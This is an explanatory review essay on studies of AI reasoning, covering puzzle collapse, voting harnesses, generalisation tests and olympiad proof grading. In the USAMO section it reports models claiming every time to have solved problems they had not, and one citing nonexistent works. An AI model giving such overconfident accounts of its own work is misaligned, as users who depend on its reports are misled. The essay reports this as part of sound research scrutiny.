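The team tried to rule out random slips by running R1 at a temperature of zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable token. R1 still collapsed, and slightly earlier, at eight disks instead of nine. So random choice among likely tokens isn't the cause, but other kinds of slips are still possible because the network can assign the highest probability to a wrong token.

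The shorter puzzles are better evidence for the skeptics. To fail an 11-move puzzle 96% of the time through independent slips, a model would have to get about a quarter of its moves wrong, and it would be hard to say that such a model could play the game. Claude's attempt at River Crossing with two pairs shows this kind of error. It rejected several legal positions as violations of the rule about agents, then missed a real violation in its final answer and declared the answer correct. The rule was in the prompt and the puzzle was tiny, so the length of the answer can't explain the failure.

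### Output limits, impossible puzzles and computer code

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the most widely shared rebuttal, was a short comment written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Alex Lawsen came up with the idea and ran the experiments. He later said he had meant the comment as "obvious satire" (quoted in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*), and according to The Decoder he called it a joke filled with errors. But some of its points are correct, and Apple's team changed their paper in response to two of the same criticisms.

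One of these criticisms concerns output limits. Lawsen estimates that a model needs about ten tokens to write each move. At that rate, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens, within the 64,000-token limit for Claude and DeepSeek's models, but 13 disks take about 82,000. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped all towers of more than 12 disks. The limit doesn't explain the collapse itself, because a complete solution for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens.

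The first version of Lawsen's comment seemed to explain the drop in accuracy. It assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would put the output limit at six or seven disks, close to where accuracy fell. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. In the revised comment, Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit, argues that models stop early by choice, and quotes an answer where a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

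Some failures may be of this kind, but Apple's simulator typically found a wrong move early in the solution. *BeyondBench* (2025), another set of reasoning tests, includes an example from Qwen3-4B, a small model. Given seven disks, it made 22 correct moves, then an invalid one that put disk 5 on disk 3. It listed 40 more moves, many of them invalid, and its answer ended at move 63 with a statement that the puzzle was finished. The shortest possible solution has 127 moves.

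Lawsen's strongest point is that Apple's original River Crossing tests included impossible puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Apple's team has since removed these puzzles. Lawsen also says that models scored zero for correctly recognising that the puzzles were impossible, but he gives no examples of a model doing so. Removing the puzzles doesn't change the finding for the models Apple tested, since they were already failing with three pairs, which is solvable.

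The remaining objection is that models do much better when they are allowed to write code. Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but says he ran too few trials for reliable statistics.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data, so having a model write one reveals little about its reasoning. They compare it to letting a student use software in an exam on integration, when the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands the method. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge a language model without tools when even ordinary chatbots come with a code interpreter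 and internet access.

As with the hospital rotas, the answer depends on whether the claim is about the network alone. But both experiments indicate, though neither side stressed it, that the models' difficulty, at least with the Tower of Hanoi, was in carrying out the method. Models could write a correct general program for the puzzle, and giving them the method did not improve their play.

Lawsen also quotes Apple's Blocks World prompt as asking for the "minimum sequence of moves", although the simulator accepted any valid solution. Finding some solution is easy, but finding the shortest is very hard in general, so a model that followed the prompt was attempting a harder problem than the one Apple scored. The prompt in Apple's revised paper no longer includes the word "minimum".

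Marcus collected seven of the replies to Apple in a post whose title says that they "fall short". He wrote elsewhere that Lawsen's comment "turned out to be an error-ridden joke" and that the facts were not on the side of the people who cited it. He is right that the comment contains errors, including a serious one in its token calculation, but the comment is correct that some of Apple's puzzles have no solution.

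In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Willison (2025) took little interest in either side and described Apple's puzzles as a more thorough version of the many trick questions that language models get wrong. Daring Fireball's *Seven Replies to the Viral Apple Reasoning Paper* (2025) quotes him as saying that the paper got far more attention than it deserved. He cares whether models are useful once people understand their limitations, and leaves aside whether they are the "road to AGI".

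### A replication with smaller steps and solvable puzzles

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council tested two of the objections in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro towers of three to ten disks, with ten attempts at each size. They asked for a few moves at a time rather than the full solution, and sent the model the resulting position with each new request, so no single answer could come near the output limit.

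This barely helped. Gemini failed consistently from about eight disks, much like the models Apple tested. Its token use per request also fell at that point, so Apple's finding about effort held for another company's model. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that output limits cannot fully explain the failures and that models have "intrinsic weaknesses" on some complex problems.

The first conclusion is sound, but the second doesn't follow from this experiment. Mistakes still accumulated when the answer was split into pieces, because nobody corrected them between requests. If the model got 1% of its moves wrong, it would have only an 8% chance of solving eight disks, regardless of how many requests it took.

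In a second version of the experiment, two copies of Gemini took turns and could see each other's moves. They began to struggle at only four disks. In most attempts they failed in a different way, making no illegal moves but going back and forth between the same positions without finishing. Because the moves were legal, these errors can't be slips in execution, so the models had either lost the plan or never had one.

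Gemini did much better on River Crossing. The researchers used only solvable puzzles, with 2 to 100 pairs and boats for two, three or four people, again with ten attempts each. Gemini reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes about 200 moves. It also had little trouble with two-person boats, which Apple had used in the three-pair puzzle where the models it tested collapsed. Gemini succeeded least often, and used the most tokens, on puzzles with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

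The puzzle with 100 pairs is easier than its length suggests. With a boat for four, one pair can stay aboard and fetch the others one pair at a time, so no actor is separated from their agent. The solution repeats the same two crossings until everyone is across. Success with 100 pairs does show that a reasoning model can write out a long list of correct moves when the pattern is simple. The puzzles with four and five pairs have no such pattern, and a solver has to plan several crossings ahead. Ten attempts is also a small sample, so a model that succeeds in all ten could have a true success rate as low as about 70%.

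### A million moves without an error

If slips are the problem, one remedy is to catch them before they spread. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, most of them at Cognizant AI Lab, did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) for a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without a reasoning mode, and asked it for only one move at a time.

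Each request contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position. Ordinary software put that position into the next request, so the model never had to read its earlier answers. The software sent each request several times, counted the replies as votes and accepted an answer only when it was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out badly formatted replies, and also those longer than 750 tokens, because the team had found that long replies were usually a sign of confusion.

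In the worst case, where all the wrong replies agree with one another, the chance of accepting the right answer at a given step is

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

where *p* is the chance that a single reply is right and *k* is the required lead. GPT-4.1-mini's error rate was on the order of one in 1,000. With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is about one in a billion per step, and the chance of getting through all 1,048,575 steps is about 99.9%. Without voting, it would be effectively zero. At 99% accuracy per reply, a lead of three votes would give only about a 34% chance of finishing, but a lead of four would raise that to 99%.

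The system solved the puzzle without error. The models' error rate per move also stayed about the same as the team added disks. This matters for the argument with Apple because models that could not cope with the complexity of a larger tower should have made more errors per move on it, even with a fresh request for each move.

The formula assumes that different replies to the same request fail independently. This was nearly true here. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, the model never got the same step wrong both times. It was not completely true, since one step of the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of voting.

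Skeptics could fairly credit much of the success to the harness. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, and the software kept track of the position. But the software did not check moves against the rules or contain the solution, so every correct move came from the model. Meyerson and colleagues say explicitly that they were testing execution, not insight, and they leave the question of whether models really reason to others. Their result shows that the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi is avoidable, but it provides little evidence about River Crossing, where the model has to find the plan.

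### What causes the errors

Two papers from 2026 examined why models make these mistakes. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi and asked for a given number of opening moves. They renumbered the disks at random, so a memorised solution would not work, and gave the models a simple rule for choosing which disk to move. Accuracy collapsed as the number of moves grew, as it had in Apple's tests.

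They blame attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much weight to give each earlier token when it produces the next one. In a long sequence of similar tokens, they argue, each irrelevant token gets slightly too much weight. The small errors add up, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: *r*, a noise rate, and *q*, roughly the number of ways in which the output can go wrong. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

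accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 / (*r* *c*²))

where *c* is the length of the task.

Raju and Netrapalli's formula predicts a sharper collapse than independent slips do. If both give 50% accuracy at 100 moves, independent slips would give 71% at 50 moves and 25% at 200, while the formula would give 94% and 16%. A model could look fully competent on short puzzles and then fail suddenly on longer ones, without any change in how it was working. Raju and Netrapalli report that the simple formula for independent slips does not fit their data well, so the table of success rates for 99% and 99.9% accuracy illustrates the general effect but does not describe real models.

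The researchers' own formula fitted well on seven of eight tasks, including multiplication and reversing a list, in tests totalling 200,000 prompts. The exception was ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors followed no regular pattern. The researchers suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow one fixed procedure, the formula fitted. This gives some support to Apple's complaint that models apply methods inconsistently across problem sizes.

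A good fit doesn't prove the explanation right. Raju and Netrapalli acknowledge that a version in which the errors grow more slowly fits about as well, and that they preferred theirs because its numbers were easier to interpret. Netrapalli works at Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models, but the paper discloses this and the data are public. Skeptics could accept the explanation and still say that a system that loses focus as a task gets longer has a serious weakness. The explanation implies that better prompts should help, and on multiplication they did. When prompted to label each digit with its place in the number, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

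Pushkin and Abbé (2026), working at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, found errors that voting cannot fix, as they report in *LEAD*. They tested OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2, both set to low reasoning effort, and two Chinese models on the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Their Checker Jumping prompts included a rule that identifies a correct move in any position, which the prompts in the earlier Apple paper did not.

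When asked for one move at a time, o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step of the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks. On Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps but was wrong more than half the time on a few. These hard steps appeared from 12 checkers of each colour for o4-mini and at 15 for GPT-5.2. Because the model kept making the same mistake, asking it more times only increased the majority for the wrong answer.

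Most errors were in writing down the new position, not in choosing the move. When a checker joined a long row of the same colour, o4-mini tended to record one checker too few, and GPT-5.2 one too many. Different models went wrong at different positions, so Pushkin and Abbé do not think the task itself sets a general limit.

To address this, they asked for the next eight moves whenever the first replies disagreed, starting from both the current position and the one before it, and took a vote among the overlapping answers. A model that failed when it started at a hard step often got through it by starting a move or two earlier. With this method, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, which take 195 moves, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% with 17 of each, which take 323. The models in Apple's 2025 tests had collapsed at 24 moves, but they were older, had to write the whole solution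 in one answer and had no rule for choosing moves.

With this method, each attempt at the 195-move puzzle used about seven million tokens, or roughly 36,000 per move, and GPT-5.2 needed more than 43 million for the 323-move one. A remedy that uses far fewer tokens might be to number the checkers, as the disks in the Tower of Hanoi are numbered, so that a model never has to copy a long row of identical letters. Pushkin and Abbé suggest this but leave the experiment to later work.

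## Controlled tests of whether models generalise beyond their training data

Outsiders who test a commercial model cannot see its training data, so they can rarely be sure that a problem is new to it. Three papers from the summer of 2025 addressed this difficulty. In two of them, researchers trained their own models from scratch, so they knew everything in the training data. In the third, researchers asked existing models to define a concept, as many textbooks do, and then to apply it to new examples.

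### Letter puzzles with unfamiliar steps

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose that the intermediate steps a model writes, called its chain of thought, imitate those in its training data and go wrong on problems that differ from the training examples. To test this, the team at Arizona State University invented exercises on four-letter strings. One operation, substitution, replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPL becomes NCCY. Another, the shift, moves the first letter to the end, so NCCY becomes CCYN. Most exercises ask for two operations in a row, and the model learns to write the string after the first operation before giving the answer.

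The team's standard model has about 68,000 parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in a network. The researchers train it only on these exercises, so they know exactly how each test differs from the training data, which they couldn't know with a public benchmark.

In one test, the model trained on three of the four possible pairs: substitution then shift, shift then substitution, and shift twice. The researchers then asked it to substitute twice. Although it had seen substitution in both positions, its accuracy fell from 100% to almost zero. In an example of this failure, a model trained only on substitution followed by a shift was given HUSP and told to substitute twice. It correctly wrote UHFC after the first substitution, but then shifted the letters and answered HFCU. The right answer is HUSP, because the second substitution reverses the first.

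Models sometimes reached the right answer through wrong steps. Substituting and then shifting gives the same result as shifting and then substituting, so a model trained on one order could answer the other correctly while writing the wrong intermediate string. The researchers then added an operation that reverses the string, which makes the order matter. A model trained to shift and reverse in one order scored zero on the other order.

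Changing the length of the strings hurt performance just as much. A model trained on four-letter strings got every exercise with three or five letters wrong, and it tended to answer five-letter exercises with four letters. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" that vanishes outside the training data.

In *GPT-5*, a post from the week of that model's launch, Marcus called the study worse news than the launch. He wrote that it "fully vindicates" what he had been saying for nearly 30 years and that the weakness persisted "even in the latest, greatest models". This overstates what the team tested, because it trained its own models, with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, only on letter exercises.

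In one test, researchers trained a model only on double shifts and then asked it for a double substitution. The model was bound to fail because the symbol for substitution never appeared in its training data. A person given only the same examples couldn't have worked out what the symbol meant either.

The paper also includes a mathematical result, which in simplified form is

error on the test ≤ error in training + Λ × (difference between training and test data) + a sampling term

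where Λ is a constant that depends on the model and the task. This limits how large the error can be. It doesn't prove that error must grow as the test moves away from the training data, because a model that generalised perfectly would satisfy the inequality too. The argument therefore depends on the experiments.

### Simulated orbits and Newton's law

Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Newton's law of gravitation made the same predictions and also explained the forces involved. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model that has learned to predict orbits has learned only the orbits, like Kepler, or also the forces, like Newton. A foundation model is a broadly trained model that can be adapted to many tasks. The team, from Harvard and MIT, simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model with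 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. The model did this almost perfectly, even for solar systems outside its training data.

Accurate orbit predictions don't show that the model learned Newton's law, since Kepler's method also produces them. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model, training it further on a small set of examples, to predict the force on each planet. Someone who knew Newton's law would need only a few examples to work out the rest, but the model predicted the forces poorly.

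To find out what rule the model was following, the researchers fine-tuned it on about 10,000 solar systems and ran software that searches for the formula that best fits its predictions. Newton's law is

F ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the software found F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which doesn't include distance at all. It found a different formula for each of the five samples. The researchers checked the procedure with a simple method that had the true masses and positions and predicted each force from the two most similar known cases. From those predictions the software recovered Newton's law every time.

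A possible objection to this test is that the force depends on the planet's mass, which no model could work out from the positions. A planet is so much lighter than its sun that its mass barely affects its path. Vafa and colleagues handle this well. They included two known forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance could explain changes in the force along the orbit. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the paths. The software still found the wrong formula, F ∝ *m*₁ / e^*r*.

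The researchers ran a similar test on the board game Othello, training a model on 20 million games to predict moves. Its top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. But when they fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board from the moves so far, it often produced the wrong board, and the wrong board often allowed the same legal moves as the right one. The model had apparently learned just enough about the position to predict a legal move.

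This partial knowledge still helped with other tasks. After the researchers fine-tuned the Othello model to identify which colour had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an identical network that had not first been trained on games. Predicting moves had therefore taught the model a good deal about the board, even though it failed the stricter test.

The paper's appendix reports a small experiment on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked it to predict the other 440. They repeated this for five solar systems. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas that fitted them did not match Newton's law of gravitation.

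These models could all have stated Newton's law if asked, and the problem was solvable. In the sample prompt, the planet's distance from the sun falls from about 27.0 to 25.6 times the Earth's, so under an inverse-square law the force should rise by about 11%. Anyone who spotted that pattern in the ten known values could have calculated the rest. This makes the result more troubling for large models than anything in the main experiment, but it covers only five solar systems, and the researchers themselves call the experiment small. It also doesn't distinguish a failure to recognise the law from mistakes in writing out hundreds of numbers. Asking the models to name the rule first would help.

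### From small models to large ones

Both studies provide strong evidence against the belief that a model which predicts its training data accurately must have learned the rule behind the data, since a single counterexample is enough to refute it. But Zhao and colleagues and Marcus draw conclusions about the whole method, and a small model's failure can't establish that every model built this way will fail.

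The best argument for extending the result is that the pattern held at every size the Arizona State team tried. Their largest model had almost 50,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and it did better on familiar exercises but failed in the same way on unfamiliar ones. However, all these models trained on the same narrow exercises. Companies usually train bigger models on more data and more varied data, so the experiment changes only part of what scaling changes.

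Variety in the training data probably matters a great deal here. A model that has seen only three pairs of operations can get a perfect training score by treating each pair as a single instruction, and nothing in its training discourages this. If it had to learn 50 operations in 2,500 possible pairs, learning each operation separately would be much simpler than memorising every pair. Researchers could train a model on most of those pairs and test it on the rest. One result in the paper hints that more variety would help. When the team changed how they packed the training text so that the model saw a range of lengths, it handled strings of a new length better.

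The current version of the paper also covers two existing models, Meta's LLaMA3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. The team fine-tuned both on the letter exercises and then changed the test. These are the shares of exercises that each model got entirely right, in per cent:

| Test | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of exercise as in fine-tuning | 100 | 100 |
| New pair of familiar operations | 8.5 | 0.01 |
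| One operation, after training on two | 0 | 0 |
| Three operations, after training on two | 0 | 0.3 |
| 5% noise added to the question | 32.3 | 10.0 |

The team regards this as confirmation that large pretrained models behave like the team's small ones. The results are striking because both models had already read an enormous amount of text before they saw the letter exercises. But the fine-tuning was long and narrow. Over 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, the models saw about three million exercises, which could easily teach a flexible model to follow one rigid template. The experiment shows only what the models did after that training, and their earlier abilities may have been broader. A simpler test would describe the two operations in plain English and ask an unmodified model to substitute twice. Raju and Netrapalli's Tower of Hanoi experiment was closer to this, since the models had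 an explicit rule and could follow it on short runs of moves.

Goedecke makes three objections to the study in a blog post, *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* The most persuasive is that the letter exercises involve computation but no reasoning, because there is only one procedure to follow. Reasoning models try an approach, notice that it isn't working and switch to another, which the exercises don't allow. The small models also learned by copying correct solutions, whereas companies train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. Still, applying a known operation twice is part of most reasoning, so a model that can't do it has a real problem.

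Goedecke also doubts that results from a model he says has about 600,000 parameters would hold at a billion or more. The results from the 3-billion-parameter models address this objection, but only with respect to size. His remaining objection is that the paper never compares models with people, who also reason badly outside their own field. That is true of difficult subjects, but a person who had learned substitution and the shift would have no trouble substituting twice. However, that person would have spent years following multi-part instructions, and the small models had not, which again suggests that breadth of training is what matters.

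Skeptics could reply, as they could about the hospital rotas, that broader training only makes more tasks familiar. Zhao and colleagues found that a few new examples quickly fixed a model's failure on a new pair of operations, but they describe such fine-tuning as "a patch, not a panacea". Their paper still uses the word "mirage" in the version published in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. To test whether broader training does more than make tasks familiar, researchers would need to train large models on varied data and hold back whole kinds of task, which few groups outside the companies could afford.

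### Defining a concept and applying it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, studied models already in use. They argue that a few exam questions can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who can explain the rules of a haiku, for example, can nearly always recognise one. If models misunderstand in ways that people don't, they could pass the same exam without grasping the concept. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend.

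"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to judge whether an example fitted the concept, to write an example, and to edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. Some of the poems came from competitions held after the models' training had ended, and economics PhD students wrote new game theory examples. Published exam questions may have been in the training data, and a benchmark built from them doesn't compare a model's explanation of an idea with its use of it.

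Mancoridis and colleagues report failure as a "potemkin rate", which is easy to misread. On a yes-or-no question, a coin toss is right half the time, so they double the error rate to make a score of 1 equivalent to guessing. This is a sensible correction, but it means that a rate of 0.55 corresponds to about 27.5% wrong answers. They didn't double the rates for writing and editing:

| Test | Reported rate | Answers actually wrong |
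|---|---|---|
| Judging examples | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Judging the model's own examples | 0.22 | 11% |
| Marking the model's own answers | 0.62 | 31% |

The reported rate is higher for judging examples than for writing or editing them, although the models made fewer mistakes when judging. They still got more than a quarter of the yes-or-no questions wrong, which is a poor result for models that had just given the right definition. DeepSeek's R1, the only reasoning model among the seven, did slightly better than average at judging and worse at editing.

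How much this result shows about understanding depends on how people would do on the same questions. The researchers argue that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, but they support this with examples, not a human failure rate. The missing rate matters more for some concepts than for others. Many students can define iambic pentameter and still write a bad line of it, and experts can disagree about whether a Reddit post shows a psychological bias. Rhyme is also a special case, because a model has to infer from text how words sound. Giving the same questions to people who had defined the concepts correctly would provide a human rate to compare with the 27.5%.

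The researchers considered whether a single definition was too easy a test, so they also required several correct judgements before crediting a model with a concept. This helped only modestly. But they counted the concept as understood only if the model then answered ten further questions correctly. This is a demanding standard, because a model that is right 90% of the time would get all ten right only about 35% of the time.

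The figure of 0.62 comes from an automated test of the same seven models plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini. When a model correctly answered a question from a public benchmark, the researchers asked it to write five related questions and answer them. The same model then marked each answer in a separate request. To catch models that approve everything, they also had the model write slightly wrong answers and mark those. They call the result a lower bound on misunderstanding, because if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the marking must be wrong.

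That reasoning shows that the model made a mistake somewhere, but the mistake need not be conceptual. In the paper's example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. This is correct, since the two people share great-great-grandparents, but Claude then marked it wrong. Claude may not understand the concept of cousins, or it may have lost count of the generations, as many people would.

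The two self-checking tests also rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were by far the least consistent at judging their own examples, disagreeing with themselves about 30% of the time, but they were among the best at marking their own answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash disagreed with its own examples less than 5% of the time but got about 43% of the marking wrong, which is close to guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, disagreed with its own examples only about 1.5% of the time and still got a third of the marking wrong. If both tests measured a general lack of understanding, the same models should do badly on both. All nine models came out in early 2025 or before, so these rates may not hold for 2026 models.

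## Written proofs at the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad

By early 2025, reasoning models matched top human contestants on exams such as the AIME, which grade only a final numerical answer. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) asked six reasoning models for full written proofs on the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), and all averaged less than 5% of the marks. The researchers are from ETH Zurich and INSAIT, an institute at Sofia University, and run MathArena, a website that tests models on new maths contests.

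### Six new problems, graded by hand

The team ran the models within hours of the problems' release in March 2025, so the models could not have trained on them. Each model tried each of the six problems four times. The team told the models that human judges would grade the proofs and deduct marks for missing steps. All four graders had been on their countries' teams for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection. Two graders independently marked each anonymised solution out of seven points, for a maximum of 42 across the six problems.

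The team also had o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet grade the same solutions, with a marking scheme and a correct solution to refer to. These are the average totals out of 42:

| Model | Human graders | Claude 3.7 Sonnet as grader | o3-mini as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.0 | 14.9 | 19.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8 | 14.1 | 10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.5 | 18.4 | 19.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 |
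| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 17.1 | 19.5 |

Human graders gave none of the nearly 150 solutions full marks. The order of the models means little, since Petrov and colleagues concede that six problems are too few to separate models of similar ability. Price made no visible difference to the scores. OpenAI's o1-pro cost $203 for its 24 attempts and tied with QwQ, a small open-weight model that cost 42 cents.

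Problem 5 is a good example of what an answer-only exam misses. It asks for every positive integer *k* such that

(C(*n*,0)^*k* + C(*n*,1)^*k* + … + C(*n*,*n*)^*k*) / (*n* + 1)

is a whole number for all positive integers *n*, where C(*n*,*i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. When *n* is 2, the expression is (1 + 2^*k* + 1) / 3, which is a whole number if *k* is even and a fraction if *k* is odd. A contestant who tries this one case can rule out the odd numbers and guess that every even number works. The guess is right, and an exam that checked only the answer would give it full marks. At the USAMO the contestant must still prove it for every *n*, which is the hard part.

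Petrov and colleagues saw models find a pattern in small cases and assert, without an argument, that it held in general.

### What the graders recorded

The graders classified the first mistake in each failed solution, and faulty logic was the most common kind. In a problem about polynomials, Claude 3.7 Sonnet argued that one quantity in a list had to be zero, wrote that "continuing this logic" they would all be zero, and based its conclusion on that. The geometry problem was to prove that a point C is the midpoint of a chord of a circle. One of o3-mini's solutions assumed that C lies outside the circle, but the midpoint of a chord is always inside it.

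Other solutions started from a strategy that could not work. In Problem 3, a game between two players, most models argued that the wrong player wins. A model often tried the same failed approach in all four attempts. The models' algebra was generally sound, though R1 made more slips than the others.

Some of the mistakes seemed to come from training. Developers train models to put their final answer in a box so that it can be checked automatically during reinforcement learning. QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfy the condition in Problem 5, but then gave 2 as the answer. Petrov and colleagues think it had learned to give a single boxed number.

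The models also claimed every time to have solved the problem, which is the "bluff" of the title. Human contestants mostly fail because they can't find a solution, and they usually know it. A mathematician could work with a model that solved one problem in twenty and said it couldn't solve the rest, but a model that presents twenty confident proofs, nineteen of them wrong, leaves the mathematician to check them all. The table suggests that another model of the time couldn't have done the checking, because the automated graders inflated scores by a factor of up to 20.

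### Two readings of the result

After testing six models, Petrov and colleagues judged current models inadequate for rigorous mathematical reasoning. They also suggested that existing training methods might be insufficient for tasks that need logical precision, and gave GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, as an example.

*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the opposite reading. Its author had written in March that models like o3-mini already had much of what they needed to solve these problems, and could probably do so with minor improvements. This forecast deserves some weight because it came before the evidence.

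Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a version dated 25 March, scored 10.3 out of 42 on the same problems, five times R1's score. The revised paper covers eleven models, and the best averaged around 30%. Petrov and colleagues still called the limitations severe, and 30% would not be a top score for a contestant. Some of the added models, including a version of R1 from 28 May, came out weeks after the solutions went online, so it is harder to rule out that they were trained on them. In all four of its attempts at Problem 6, one of the newer models cited works that the graders could not find.

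### The gold medals of July 2025

In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced scores of 35 out of 42 at the IMO, which is about as difficult as the USAMO. Both had solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal, but the evidence for the two scores differs.

The IMO's own graders marked Google's solutions. Google DeepMind (2025) quotes Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirming the score and saying graders found most of the proofs easy to follow. The system, an advanced version of Gemini, worked in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit for each session. OpenAI did not go through the IMO's process, so the IMO can't verify its score, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad*. But OpenAI published its solutions, as Willison notes, so any mathematician could check them. Epoch AI's author examined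 both sets of proofs and accepted them. Neither system used tools or the internet, according to Willison.

An Epoch AI article nonetheless argues that the medals are weak evidence of new abilities. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems on the MOHS scale. The five problems that the systems solved were rated from 5 to 25, and most could be solved with the obvious approach. The sixth was rated 50, a level that only two other IMO problems had reached since 2000, and no AI system even found the right answer. Google had already announced in May that Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, had solved a problem rated 30 from the 2025 USAMO.

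The systems' reliability impressed the author. Each system could submit only one solution per problem, and the five proofs contained no logical gaps. An OpenAI researcher also claimed that the company's model knew it had not solved the sixth problem. If so, that is a bigger change from March than the change in score, since the earlier models had claimed success every time.

### The contests of 2026

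The 2026 IMO, held in Shanghai, was a better test of hard problems. The UK team tied for eighth out of 117 countries, yet five of its six members scored 0 or 1 on both Problem 3 and Problem 6, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). The gold medal boundary was 29 points.

Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote abroad), announced perfect scores of 42. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42. Companies received the problems after the contestants had sat the exam, and had to answer by a deadline. Xiaohongshu says that the IMO's organisers graded its solutions and that it allowed no human intervention. The public evidence for official grading is therefore weaker than in 2025, when the IMO's president confirmed Google's result.

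Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, credits the score of 42 to Xiaohongshu's model dots-note-3.0, the lightest of a family of three. But DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) attributes it to a branch of that model running in a special harness, which repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them. People who download the published model won't get the same system.

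Several other perfect scores had no official grading. Deedy Das, an investor, reported 42 out of 42 for four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked those solutions, according to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), which criticises much of the press for treating all six results as equivalent. Cline, a software company, reports in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* that DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, scored 30 for 12 cents, with other models doing the grading. The gold boundary was 29, so the model would miss gold if the graders had given it two points too many.

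MathArena's grading of the 2026 USAMO is the closest match to the original experiment. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), by the group behind *Proof or Bluff?*, describes how a jury of language models marked every solution and humans then reviewed them all. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, or 40 points out of 42. GPT-5.5, released in April, a month after the contest, scored 98.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4%, DeepSeek-v4-Pro 60.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 47%. All five did far better than the best of the original six models a year before. The group now cites its 2025 result as the baseline for this progress.

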